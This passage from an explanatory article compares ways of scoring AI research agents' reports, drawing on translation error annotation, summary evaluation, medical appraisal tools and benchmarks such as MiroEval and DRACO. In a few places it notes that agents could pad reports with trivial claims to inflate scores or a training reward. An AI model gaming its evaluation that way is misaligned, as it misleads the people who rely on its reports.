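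Citation counts have the same weakness. Shi and colleagues point out that an agent can get more accurate citations by citing several pages with the same information. A checklist is harder to exploit because each item counts only once. When the *RubricAtlas* team made 30 reports 40% longer with irrelevant text, or repeated some of their paragraphs, completeness scores didn't detectably rise. The test could have missed an increase of up to about 3 points, and it didn't include filler on the report's own topic.

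Auditors can limit the effect of padding by checking only the claims that matter, as Huang and colleagues did by sampling claims by importance and risk. But someone has to decide which claims matter, and the relevance filter in *DeepTRACE* shows how much that decision can change the result.

### When to doubt a low score and when a high one

A low score deserves doubt if most of the failed claims are unverifiable rather than wrong, especially if the auditor read only search excerpts. It also deserves doubt if the report combines many sources and the auditor judged each citation alone, or if the score covers only a small part of the text.

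A high score deserves doubt if many of the claims are trivial, or if the auditor checked only claims with citations, looked only at the cited pages, or accepted any page on the right topic as support. The score also doesn't measure omissions unless someone has compared the report with a list of what it should cover.

Readers can test an audit's score by rechecking some of the claims, but they need to sample both passed and failed claims. Suppose an audit passes 60 of 100 claims. A reader rechecks 20 of the 40 failed claims and finds that 10 are sound, which suggests that about 80% of all the claims are sound. If the reader also rechecks 20 of the passed claims and finds 4 bad ones, the estimate drops to 68%, because about 12 of the 60 passed claims are probably bad.

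Tests of the checkers can be one-sided in a similar way, as the one in *DeepResearchEval* was. When Huang and colleagues tested DeepFact-Eval on SciFact, an older collection of scientific claims, they also rechecked only the cases where the checker disagreed with the original label. The recheck raised DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%, though it couldn't reveal cases where the checker and the label agreed but were both wrong.

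## How translation, summarisation and medical evidence appraisal handled the same disagreement

Machine translation researchers have compared overall scores with itemised error counts for years, and the two methods have sometimes ranked systems very differently. Studies of summaries found similar conflicts. In medicine, the main tools for appraising studies no longer add up quality points, and one serious flaw can limit a study's overall rating.

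### One score or a list of errors

Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has people judge competing translation systems. In 2017 it adopted direct assessment, in which a judge gives each translated segment (a sentence or short paragraph) one score from 0 to 100. This is quick, but the score doesn't show where the errors are.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is closer to a claim audit. The judge marks every error in a segment, names its type and labels its severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used these weights:

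| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to separate its errors | 25 |
| Major, such as a change of meaning that could mislead | 5 |
| Minor, such as awkward wording | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |

Judges mark at most five errors per segment, and a major error has a weight of 5, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it best combined stable rankings with clear differences between systems, so the weight isn't an estimate of how much harm a major error does.

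The study applied MQM to news translations from WMT 2020, covering 1,418 segments translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. Each segment had ten translations, two or three of them by people. Six professional translators per language pair marked the errors, with three assigned to each segment. For comparison, other professionals and a group of crowd workers gave each translated segment a single score from 0 to 6.

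The table shows how closely each set of single scores matched the MQM ranking. The rank correlations follow from the published rankings.

| Single scores compared with MQM | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Original WMT evaluation | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Professional translators, 0 to 6 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The rankings of the human translations changed most. In the original Chinese–English evaluation, a human translation came last of nine versions, but under MQM it ranked above every machine translation. One of the German versions was a paraphrase in which linguists had changed as much of the wording and sentence structure as they could. It rose from last place to third under MQM, behind the other two human versions. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate. Without the human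 versions, the correlations between the original evaluation and MQM rise to 0.50 and 0.36.

In this study, the professionals who gave a single score produced almost the same ranking as those who marked errors. The choice of judges therefore seems to explain most of the change, though people often cite the study as evidence for marking errors. Some of the professionals' advantage may come from averaging, because they rated each segment three times, while the crowd workers rated it once.

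Marking errors made more difference to single segments, where the two groups of professionals had a Kendall's tau of only about 0.5, meaning they put roughly three quarters of pairs in the same order. In research-agent benchmarks, agreement is also closer on systems than on single reports.

Severity also mattered more than the number of errors. Only 12% of the errors in the English–German translations were major, but ranking the versions by major errors alone gives almost the same order as ranking them by the full score. An audit loses information about severity if it counts a misspelt name and a reversed conclusion as one bad claim each.

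MQM needs a lot of expert work. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking takes about 950 ratings per system for English–German and 3,700 for Chinese–English. Even then, annotators miss errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) had annotators review and edit existing annotations, which could be their own, another person's or a program's. The second pass improved the annotations, mostly by finding errors the first had missed.

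### Marking errors before giving a score

Error Span Annotation (ESA) combines the two methods. The judge first marks each error as minor or major, without naming its type. The judge then scores the segment from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible, but no formula connects the marks to the score.

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) tested its method, ESA, on 13 English–German translations of the same texts from WMT 2023. A typical annotator took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 seconds with MQM. The MQM specialists also earned twice as much per hour, so ESA cost about a third as much per segment. Both methods ranked 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as WMT's own MQM results.

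Kocmi and colleagues report that ESA annotators agreed better on every measure, but their table contains an exception.

| Agreement on scores for single segments | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Different annotators, ordinary correlation | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Different annotators, Kendall's tau | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Same annotator two months later, ordinary correlation | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Same annotator two months later, Kendall's tau | 0.15 | 0.21 |

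All of these values are low. The comparison between different annotators also favours ESA, because the two MQM groups used different software and saw the documents in a different order. One group marked 3.37 errors per segment and the other marked 0.53 on the same translations.

In both ESA groups, the annotator's own score for a segment agreed better with WMT's MQM score than a score calculated from the error marks did (a tau of 0.23 and 0.25, compared with 0.17 and 0.24). One reason is that a formula can count the same mistake twice. When a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb for entering data, the annotator marked both parts of the verb, so the formula counted two errors. The formula also gives long segments lower scores because they have more room for errors.

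An overall score can reflect errors that the annotator didn't mark. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. ESA annotators marked the planted error in 56% of cases but gave the damaged version a lower score in 86%. MQM annotators marked the error more often, in 76% of cases, and gave the damaged version a lower score in 78%.

Still, the annotators' scores mostly followed the severity of the errors. The formula that best predicted the scores gave a major error 4.8 times the weight of a minor one, close to the factor of 5 that Freitag and colleagues had chosen for statistical reasons.

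The study doesn't show how much marking errors *first* helps, because Kocmi and colleagues didn't have the same annotators score segments without marking errors. They used older direct-assessment scores from other people, which ranked systems less accurately but did nearly as well on single segments, with a tau of 0.21. Hwang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from research reports, where citation quality seemed to influence experts' preferences more after they had checked the citations.

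### What WMT uses now

WMT switched to ESA in 2024. In 2025, professional annotators used ESA for most language pairs and MQM for two, English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). WMT (2026) names a variant called cESA as this year's standard. The "c" probably stands for "contrastive", since *Contrastive ESA* (2026) proposes that judges assess several translations at once.

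WMT's 2025 results also show the risk of relying on automatic judges. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human judges placed it well below the best systems.

Researchers still disagree about which method is best. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) criticises both MQM and ESA for concentrating on accuracy. Its alternative, RATE, has five levels of severity and scores accuracy and fluency separately (*Beyond Prompts*, 2026). In one comparison, RATE found reliable differences between all eight systems, while WMT's ESA annotations sorted them into only four groups. These finer distinctions don't prove that RATE's ranking is right, because a method can consistently measure the wrong quality.

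### Summaries that readers prefer

Summary writers have to choose what to leave out, which translators mostly don't. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (not the team that studied search engines) tested whether overall ratings reflect that choice. They split human-written summaries of news articles into short facts, and crowd workers checked which of these facts each system's summary contained. This method measures coverage but, unlike a claim audit, doesn't detect false statements.

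Crowd workers also rated the summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 5. Some saw only the summary, some also saw the article, and some compared the summary with the human-written one. The table gives correlations across 12 systems.

| Overall rating | Correlation with the fact check | Correlation with summary length |
|---|---|---|
| Summary alone | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Summary and article | −0.09 | 0.88 |
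| Summary and human-written summary | 0.76 | −0.55 |

Raters ranked the systems almost the same way whether or not they had seen the article. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.93, even though people who haven't seen an article can't know whether a summary covers its main points. Both groups preferred longer summaries.

The correlation of −0.09 exaggerates the conflict, though, because the fact check penalises length. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues set the penalty so that scores would be unrelated to length. Longer summaries contained more of the facts, and across the 12 systems the rank correlation between length and the score before the penalty was about 0.78. The readers' preference for long summaries was therefore partly a preference for more content, and their ratings would probably agree much better with a simple count of facts.

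But length can't explain the ratings for GPT-3, an early large language model. Its summaries and those of BART, an older system, both averaged 69.5 words. Readers who saw the article gave GPT-3 a higher score (3.76 compared with 3.52), although its summaries contained fewer of the listed facts (27% compared with 37%). They gave the human-written summaries the lowest score, 2.94. Either fluent writing impressed them or they disagreed with the human writers about what mattered. If they disagreed, GPT-3 may have lost marks in the fact check for a reasonable choice of content.

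The fact check was more consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, compared with 0.22 for ratings by people who saw the article. However, the research team wrote the list of facts, so the 0.76 doesn't include disagreement over how to split a summary into facts. *QAPyramid* (2024) points out that such units have no systematic definition and vary between annotators.

### Fine and coarse ratings of the same quality

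Part of the conflict in the news study comes from asking different questions. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) instead had people judge one quality, faithfulness to the source, in two ways. Raters gave a whole summary a single coarse score, or they labelled each clause as faithful or not, which produced a fine score equal to the share of faithful clauses. The 120 summaries were about 200 words long and covered science fiction stories and biomedical papers.

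Three people judged each summary by each method. The table shows the average standard deviation of their scores, on a scale of 100 points.

| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Judges disagreed less when they worked clause by clause, but the two methods ranked the systems in the same order. The comparison covers only a few systems, so it is weak evidence that the methods usually agree. But it fits the news study, where overall ratings matched the fact check much better when raters compared each summary with the text the facts came from.

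A smaller spread also doesn't prove that the clause-by-clause scores are more accurate, because all three judges agree perfectly if they overlook the same false clause. The spread may be smaller because averaging many yes-or-no labels evens out individual mistakes, while people can use a 1-to-100 scale in very different ways. For the stories, the two kinds of rating also came from different people.

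Krishna and colleagues reduced the work by labelling only a random half of the clauses. This produced nearly the same ranking of summaries as labelling all of them (a tau of 0.78 to 0.89), though the judges' scores varied 30% to 40% more. The method works best when errors are common. If a long report contains one disastrous error, an auditor who checks a random half of its claims has a 50% chance of missing it.

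This score also weights every clause equally, which Krishna and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They suggest giving important clauses more weight, but note that importance depends on the subject and the reader's needs.

### Why medicine stopped adding up quality points

Many medical reviewers used to decide how far to trust a clinical trial by adding up points for good practice, such as assigning patients at random or reporting how many dropped out.

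In 1999, Peter Jüni and colleagues used 25 published scales to score the overall quality of the same 17 trials, which compared a newer form of the blood thinner heparin with the standard form for preventing clots after surgery. With six scales, the newer drug looked better only in the low-quality trials, while with seven others it looked better only in the high-quality ones. With the remaining 12, the results differed little between low- and high-quality trials. A reviewer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the drug depending on the choice of scale.

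Adding points lets a strength in one area make up for an unrelated weakness in another. A clearly reported trial can get a high total score even if the people measuring its results knew who had received which drug. Jüni and colleagues found that this weakness made the newer drug look better than it was, although total scores were not significantly related to the drug's measured effect. They recommended assessing each relevant aspect of a trial separately.

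AMSTAR 2, a tool for appraising systematic reviews, follows this approach. It has 16 items, of which seven are critical. According to *Clinical and Radiographic Outcomes of Calcium-Silicate-Based Materials in Primary-Tooth Pulpotomy*, an overview of dental research, the critical items ask whether the reviewers:

- wrote a protocol before they started
- searched the literature thoroughly
- listed the studies they excluded and gave reasons
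- assessed the risk of bias in the studies they included
- combined the results with suitable statistics
- considered the risk of bias when interpreting the results
- checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive findings.

*Poststroke eHealth Technologies–Based Rehabilitation for Upper Limb Recovery* explains that the verdict in a review of stroke treatments then depends on the kind of flaw.

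| Confidence in the review | Critical flaws | Non-critical weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| High | None | None or one |
| Moderate | None | More than one |
| Low | One | Any number |
| Critically low | More than one | Any number |

A review that meets 15 of the 16 items is rated "low" if the missing one is critical, while a review that meets only the seven critical items can still be rated "moderate" unless the appraisers decide to lower it further. Ranking the two reviews by the number of items met would reverse their order.

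RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for assessing the risk of bias in a single trial result, has a similar rule. Appraisers answer questions about five possible sources of bias: how patients were assigned, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, how the outcome was measured, and selective reporting. Each source is rated "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". The result is rated low-risk overall only if all five sources are, and one high-risk source makes it high-risk. Several ratings of "some concerns" can also make it high-risk.

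These rules can be so strict that they barely separate good work from bad. *Effects of exercise and physical activity on circulating inflammaging- and immunosenescence-related biomarkers* used AMSTAR 2 on 21 reviews and rated 11 critically low, nine low, one moderate and none high. Small chances of failure compound here too, so a review with an 80% chance of meeting each of the seven critical items, independently of the others, has only a 21% chance of meeting them all.

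The verdict also depends on which items count as critical. In AMSTAR 2, failing to list the excluded studies lowers the verdict as much as failing to assess bias in the included ones, though many readers would worry more about the unassessed bias. Both tools assess methods, so a review rated critically low can still have reached the right conclusion.

### What carries over to research reports

The simplest idea to borrow is the order of work in ESA, where an annotator looks for errors and then rates the whole text. Annotators can do this quickly because the source text is next to the translation, but the doctors in the health study took about six minutes to check one fact, roughly ten times as long as an ESA annotator needs for a whole segment.

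Translation studies, like the peer-review trials, may overstate how good expert judges would be at rating research reports, because a translator can spot a mistranslation by comparing two short texts.

Severity is useful in both fields but harder to judge in a report. A change of meaning in one segment of a translation usually does limited damage to the rest, while a wrong claim in a report can undermine a conclusion several pages later. Giving the Tolverton tram's opening year as 2011 instead of 2012 is a minor error if the passage only describes the tram, but it could be a major one if the report argues that the tram reduced road deaths. An auditor therefore has to know what the report concludes before rating each error's severity.

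WMT (2025) warns that serious translation flaws can get "hidden in the average", and runs separate tests for particular weaknesses. The medical appraisal tools AMSTAR 2 and RoB 2 let one flaw limit the overall rating. A similar rule could limit a report's rating when its conclusion depends on a false claim.

Checking for omissions is the hardest part of these methods to apply to research reports. Translation judges can find missing content by comparing the translation with its source, and ESA includes a special tag for it. Summary judges also have a limited source, though Krishna and colleagues' annotators said they had to read all of it, even when software highlighted the relevant sentences. A research report draws on whatever the agent found, and no single document contains everything the report should have included.

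Omissions are also hard to check in systematic reviews, because nobody can list every study that a review might have missed. Appraisers using AMSTAR 2 instead check whether the reviewers searched thoroughly and explained what they excluded. An auditor could check a research agent the same way, but only with its search record, which readers of a finished report don't usually have.

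## Rules for combining the two scores

Someone who has to pick one research agent can't act directly on two scores that rank the agents differently. Benchmarks usually combine the scores with a formula, and the choice of formula can change the ranking.

### Four systems under four rules

The four systems below come from the text-only tasks in *MiroEval* and include Kimi and Manus, the two with the largest mismatches.

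| System | Rubric score | Supported share | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum | Gate at 70% supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 73.8 | 83.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 73.8 | Passes, first |
| Kimi | 75.7 | 65.4 | 70.6 | 70.4 | 65.4 | Fails |
| Claude | 67.3 | 69.8 | 68.6 | 68.5 | 67.3 | Fails by 0.2 |
| Manus | 55.4 | 72.6 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 55.4 | Passes, second |

A weighted average gives the rubric score a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and the supported share gets the rest:

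*combined score = w × rubric score + (1 − w) × supported share*

With equal weights, a point gained on one score makes up for a point lost on the other. This suits a reader who would accept that exchange, such as a student who wants many leads and plans to check them. But this rule sets no minimum for either score, so a report with 95 for quality and only 45% of its claims supported gets 70, the same as a report with 70 on both.

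It helps to know which weights would change the ranking. OpenAI leads these four systems unless the rubric has more than 90% of the weight. Kimi ranks above Claude only if the rubric has more than 34%.

The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

*combined score = √(rubric score × supported share)*

The unbalanced report now gets 65, while the balanced one still gets 70. A zero on either score makes the result zero, which is reasonable if a report is worthless without both qualities. For the scores that benchmarks report, though, the penalty for imbalance is small. It is roughly the squared gap between the two scores divided by eight times their average, or only 0.6 points for Manus. The rule also requires a meaningful zero. The worst of the 13 systems in *MiroEval* has a rubric score of 55, so it is hard to say what a report with a score of zero would look like.

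The minimum is the lower of the two scores. It puts Claude above Kimi, because Claude's lower score is 67.3 and Kimi's is 65.4. This makes sense for a reader who needs a report to be good in both respects, but raising a system's higher score doesn't change its result.

The minimum also treats a rubric mark and a percentage of claims as if they had the same unit. If a more generous judge added 15 points to every rubric score and the supported shares stayed the same, Manus would rise from last place to second under the minimum, while ranking by the average would keep the same order. Changing the judge did raise rubric scores by that much in *MiroEval*, although the supported shares rose too.

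A gate sets a minimum for one score and then ranks whatever passes by the other:

*combined score = rubric score if supported share ≥ gate; otherwise the report fails*

Gates work best when one defect makes everything else irrelevant, which is the idea behind the critical items in AMSTAR 2. Choosing the threshold is difficult because it can change the ranking. If the gate requires a supported share of 65%, all four systems pass. Kimi only just passes, but it ranks first because only rubric scores count after the gate. At 70%, Kimi fails and Manus ranks second, despite having the lowest rubric score of all 13 systems.

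Claude failed by 0.2 points, which is well within the chance variation of an audit. Gemini's supported share on the attachment tasks varied by 3.7 points over three audits of the same reports. If Claude's supported share varied similarly, allowing for the larger number of text-only tasks, Claude would pass more than four out of ten repeat audits.

Single reports vary even more. If each claim had an independent 70% chance of passing, a report with 58 claims, about the average for Claude, would typically have a pass rate 6 percentage points above or below 70%. A fairer gate would therefore have a margin around its threshold. Reports above the margin would pass, reports below it would fail, and the auditor would check more claims in reports within it.

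For the same reason, it matters whether a rule applies to reports or to systems. Suppose one report scores 90 for quality and 50 for support, and another from the same system scores 50 and 90. The system averages 70 on both measures, so its minimum is 70, although each report's minimum is 50. A plain average of the two scores is 70 for each report and for the system. The published scores are averages over tasks, so the table can't show what results the minimum or the gate would give for individual reports.

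### Why equal weights may not be equal

When two scores are averaged with equal weights, the one with the wider spread has more influence on the ranking. If every system's share of supported claims were between 70% and 72%, differences in that share could change the average by at most one point, and the ranking would depend almost entirely on the rubric score.

A simple measure of a score's influence is its weight times its standard deviation, which shows how far a typical difference between systems moves the average. On the text-only tasks in *MiroEval*, the standard deviations are 7.2 points for the rubric and 6.2 for the supported share, so equal weights give the two scores nearly equal influence. On the attachment tasks, the standard deviations are 8.1 and 3.5, so with equal weights, being one standard deviation better adds 4.1 points to a system's average for the rubric but only 1.7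 for the supported share.

The usual remedy is to put both scores on a common scale before averaging them:

*standard score = (system's score − average of all systems) ÷ standard deviation*

Standardising the two scores gives them equal influence, but it also magnifies differences that may be due to chance. On the attachment tasks, for example, most of the supported shares differ by less than the chance variation of an audit. The standard scores also depend on which other systems are in the comparison. Adding a system with very poor citations spreads out the supported shares, which shrinks the gaps between the other systems' standard scores.

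### Counting harm instead of errors

None of these formulas distinguishes a wrong date from a wrong dose. Deductions can, if each error costs points in proportion to its severity, as in the MQM method for translations:

*combined score = rubric score − sum of the severity weights of all errors*

The size of the deduction for each wrong claim can change how the systems rank. In *MiroEval*'s published counts, which don't include severity, Kimi's reports average 8.5 wrong claims each, compared with 4.8 for Claude and 2.7 for Manus. With a one-point deduction per wrong claim, Kimi stays ahead of both. It falls behind Claude when the deduction exceeds 2.3 points and behind Manus when it exceeds 3.5.

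Deductions are useful when experts agree on which errors are serious and the reports are of similar length. Length matters because long reports tend to lose more points. Dividing the deductions by the number of claims corrects for this, but it rewards padding.

Expected loss replaces the severity weights with an estimate of what the errors would cost a particular reader:

*value to the reader = benefit of the report − sum over claims of (chance the claim is wrong × chance the reader relies on it × cost if so)*

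As an invented example, suppose two reports on a medicine each contain 50 claims and each save a clinic £500 worth of work. An audit has shown that ten dates are wrong in Report A and one dose is wrong in Report B, so the probability that each of these 11 claims is wrong is 1. All the other claims are correct.

| | Report A: ten wrong dates | Report B: one wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Supported share | 80% | 98% |
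| Chance the reader relies on each wrong claim | 20% | 30% |
| Cost if the reader does | £10 | £50,000 |
| Expected loss | £20 | £15,000 |
| Benefit minus expected loss | £480 | −£14,500 |

Report B has a much higher supported share but would do far more harm than good. The result hardly depends on the exact figures. Even if a dose had only a 1% chance of being wrong, its expected loss would be £150, more than seven times the loss from ten dates known to be wrong.

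The formula also shows when an automatic audit isn't enough. Based on the error rates Huang and colleagues published for DeepFact-Eval, about 14% of the claims it passed were unsupported. If one in five of those was actually wrong, a dose that had passed the audit would still have an expected loss of about £430, most of the report's benefit. The tested claims were unusually error-prone, so the risk for an ordinary one should be lower, but a doctor would still be wise to look up the dose.

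Looking up a dose lowers the expected loss from an error, because the doctor is less likely to rely on a wrong figure. The same report can therefore be valuable to a doctor who checks every dose but dangerous to a patient who doesn't. A benchmark can't publish one expected loss that applies to everyone, but it could publish the errors and let readers weight them by the harm each would cause in their own use.

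This rule is the most complete and the hardest to use. Someone has to estimate how often readers rely on each kind of claim, and people may reasonably refuse to assign a number to harm to a patient. The sum also counts the same harm more than once if several wrong claims lead to the same bad decision, so in that case it is better to add up harm by decision than by claim. Omissions need a separate term because a missing warning isn't a claim.

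The expected-loss formula roughly reduces to the supported share if readers rely on every claim equally and every error does the same harm. Severity weights drop the assumption of equal harm. Expected loss is therefore useful for checking what a simpler rule assumes, even when nobody can fill in the numbers.

### How current benchmarks combine their scores

Four benchmarks handle the two scores differently. *MiroEval* takes a plain average of the rubric score and the supported share, and also reports an overall score that includes a grade for the research process. On the plain average, MiroMind's own MiroThinker-H1 leads OpenAI 78.9 to 78.6. OpenAI would come first if the supported share had more than 57% of the weight, though an equal split is a natural choice.

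*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the parts separate. It scores reports on 50 expert-level tasks along seven dimensions. A judge model marks five of these, including analytical soundness and format, using 101 fixed rubric items and expert notes on what each report should cover. The other two, information integrity and information sufficiency, come from an audit that also traces uncited claims back to citations earlier in the report. In the reports examined, 37.5% of the claims that needed outside evidence had no citation of their own.

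They also publish the plain mean of the seven scores, where scores that vary more between systems have a larger effect on the differences in the mean. Across the 16 systems, integrity runs from 1.07 to 6.97 out of 10, while format and style runs only from 6.65 to 8.11. Each score has a weight of one seventh, so the gap between the best and worst systems is worth 0.84 points in the mean for integrity and 0.21 for format and style.

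GPT-5.2 with reasoning but no web search has the highest average of the 16 systems on the five rubric dimensions, at 6.99. It ranks eighth on the mean of all seven, at 5.89, because its integrity score is only 2.11. Someone who saw only the 5.89 might think its writing is mediocre, when it writes very well but gives hardly any evidence. Han and colleagues suggest that including a lot of outside information can blur a report's argument, which would explain why systems with search often did worse on the rubric.

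The sufficiency score has a weakness of its own, because part of it rewards quantity:

*points for amount of information = 1 + (number of sound claims − 1) ÷ 15, rounded down, to a maximum of 10*

A report with 30 sound claims gets 2 points on this measure, and one with 136 gets all 10. The count includes claims that need no outside source, so a writer could raise it by adding easy statements.

To test the rubric half, Han and colleagues had two experts give each of 45 reports an overall rating. When a judge model gave only an overall score, its scores had an average correlation of 0.63 with the experts' ratings. Splitting the judgement into many rubric items barely changed this (0.64), but adding the experts' notes on each task raised it to 0.73. These figures are rough because each correlation covers only the three reports on one task. The test left out the two audit dimensions, so the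 mean of all seven dimensions has not been checked against experts' ratings.

The weights in *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, come closest to expected loss. Its 100 tasks have about 39 criteria each, and a judge model decides whether a report meets each one. Most criteria describe something desirable and add points. Of the 3,934 criteria, 415 describe faults, which subtract points:

*score = sum of the weights of all criteria met ÷ sum of all positive weights*

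The score can't go below 0% or above 100%. Outside medicine, a report typically loses 10 to 25 points for a fault. It loses at least 50 for harmful clinical guidance and up to 500 for a dangerous medical recommendation, while no positive criterion is worth more than 20. If the positive weights on a task add up to 300, a report could meet every positive criterion and still score zero because of one dangerous recommendation, so the deduction works as a gate.

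In medicine, the two versions of Perplexity's agent have the same unweighted pass rate, 79.2%, but their weighted scores are 80.5% and 73.6%. Over all ten subject areas, though, the seven systems rank in the same order with or without weights, and Perplexity's own agent comes first.

A penalty applies only if the rubric's writers foresaw the fault. Under factual accuracy, *DRACO* averages 20.1 criteria per task for facts a report should state, but only 0.4 for faults. A false claim on a point nobody anticipated may therefore not lower the score. The score also depends on the judge. The leading system gets 70.5% from one judge model, 75.5% from another and 50.4% from a third, so a passing threshold of 70% would have to change with the judge.

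*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the audit to check individual judgements and doesn't give it a score. A judge model scores each report against criteria for the task and also compares reports in pairs. When a judgement depends on a doubtful claim, the model can request a check of the evidence. The finding then goes back to that criterion or comparison, and the record shows whether it changed the result.

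They describe three cases:

- A report by Gemini described one method of removing alcohol from wine but cited a study of another method. Its evidence score fell from 4 to 3 out of 5, and a competing report's slight advantage became a clear one.
- A task allowed only research from before May 2024. A report relied on a study from September 2024, and its score for respecting the time limit fell from 4 to 3.
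- Official documentation confirmed OpenAI's explanation of why a piece of monitoring software uses extra memory, and its evidence score rose from 4 to 5.

The third case shows that an audit can also raise a rating. An average of the two scores leaves out all of this detail.

It is less clear whether the findings improve the final verdict. A human reviewer compared 80 pairs of reports, and the judge model matched 69 of the reviewer's preferences both with the findings and without them. The checks may have affected too few comparisons to matter. But the reviewer hadn't seen the findings, so there is no reason to expect that telling the judge about a hidden error would make it agree with the reviewer more often. A plain request to compare the two reports did almost as well, matching 67 of the 80.

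Wu and colleagues do combine their criteria into a total, and its stated weights are misleading in the way described above. Responsiveness to the task has a weight of 30% and readability 20%. But across the nine systems, readability scores range from 12 to 75 and responsiveness scores from 70 to 94, so readability can change the total by about 12 points and responsiveness by only 7.

### The case for one number and the case against

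Some decisions need a single number. A ranking has to put every system in order, and a buyer has to choose one product. A developer who trains an agent by rewarding good reports needs one reward for each report. Readers who combine the two scores by instinct may also not know what weights they are using, whereas a published formula shows its weights, so others can criticize them.

The best formula depends on the decision. A buyer with a strict requirement can apply a gate first, then compare the quality of the reports that pass. A gate works badly as a training reward because an agent that improves its supported share from 40% to 65% gets no extra reward if the gate is at 70%. Deductions reward every improvement. With any formula, training pushes an agent towards the easiest way to score well, which could be padding if the supported share is part of the reward.

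The main objection to combining the scores into one number is that the weights reflect a choice of values, but the result looks like a measurement. In *CompareDR*, OpenAI's agent leads LongCat, a system from Meituan, by 83.1 to 82.6. Moving five percentage points of weight from readability to insight would put LongCat first. Neither set of weights is wrong, but a reader who sees only the ranking can't tell how easily it could change. Some of the benchmark's authors work at Meituan, which is another reason to report the scores separately.

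Without a formula, one system ranks above another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. This rule settles only two of the six pairs among the four systems in the worked example, placing OpenAI above Claude and Manus. Kimi has the highest rubric score and the lowest supported share, so it cannot be ranked against any of the others.

Across all 13 systems in *MiroEval*, however, this rule settles 51 of the 78 pairs. Only MiroThinker-H1 and OpenAI have no other system ahead of them on both scores. A buyer who trusted the benchmark would therefore need to weigh one score against the other only when choosing between those two.

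Two separate scores are best for readers with different needs, but they fail when someone needs a decision on a pair the rule can't settle. A benchmark can serve both kinds of reader by publishing the separate scores, a combined score, and the range of weights over which the ranking stays the same.

### Auditing before rating

All these rules combine the scores after two separate gradings. The alternative is to let an expert combine the evidence, in this order:

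1. An auditor checks the claims that carry the report's conclusion.
2. The expert reads the report together with the findings.
3. The expert gives the overall rating and notes which findings affected it.

The auditor can choose which claims to check by asking whether the conclusion would change if a claim were false. In a report that credits Tolverton's tram with making the roads safer, the conclusion depends on the opening date and the number of deaths each year, but not on the length of the line. At six minutes per fact, the doctors' speed in the health study, checking ten such claims would take an hour, while checking all 87 claims in an average Gemini report from *DeepResearchEval* would take almost nine hours. The auditor should also look for omissions that would change the conclusion, such as a fatal side effect.

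The expert needs the evidence behind each finding, not just a percentage, because the auditor may be wrong. Wu and colleagues found checks that mixed up publication years or lowered a score only because a source was inaccessible. An expert who sees the source passage can reject such a finding. The expert can also judge how serious an error is, whereas the formulas in this section can account for severity only if someone supplies the weights.

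If a report's conclusion depends on a wrong claim and nothing else in the report supports that conclusion, the expert should cap the overall rating, however good the rest is. Because this gate depends on one decisive error rather than the percentage of claims that are wrong, adding trivial true statements can't help a report pass it.

Evidence supports only parts of this procedure. Experts can use an audit well when they label single claims, as specialists did in Huang and colleagues' study. The evidence that checking first changes an overall rating is indirect, and comes from Error Span Annotation and the experts in Hwang and colleagues' study.

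None of these studies tested the central step, which would require giving some experts an audit of an AI-written report, giving others only the report, and comparing their overall ratings. *CompareDR* made a similar comparison with a judge model, and the overall agreement didn't change. The studies also don't show whether two auditors would agree on which claims a conclusion depends on.

Researchers could feasibly test this directly by planting an error in a claim that the conclusion depends on and randomly assigning experts to rate the report with or without the audit. The test would need about 64 independent ratings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The experts who worked with Han and colleagues took an average of 1.5 hours per report, so 128 ratings would take about 190 hours, less than half the time the scientists in the peer-review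 study spent labelling criticisms.

The same experiment could include a trivial planted error and a false audit finding. If the procedure works, the serious error should lower the rating much more than the trivial one, and the experts should reject the false finding after reading the evidence. If they accept it, they are trusting the audit too much instead of the report.
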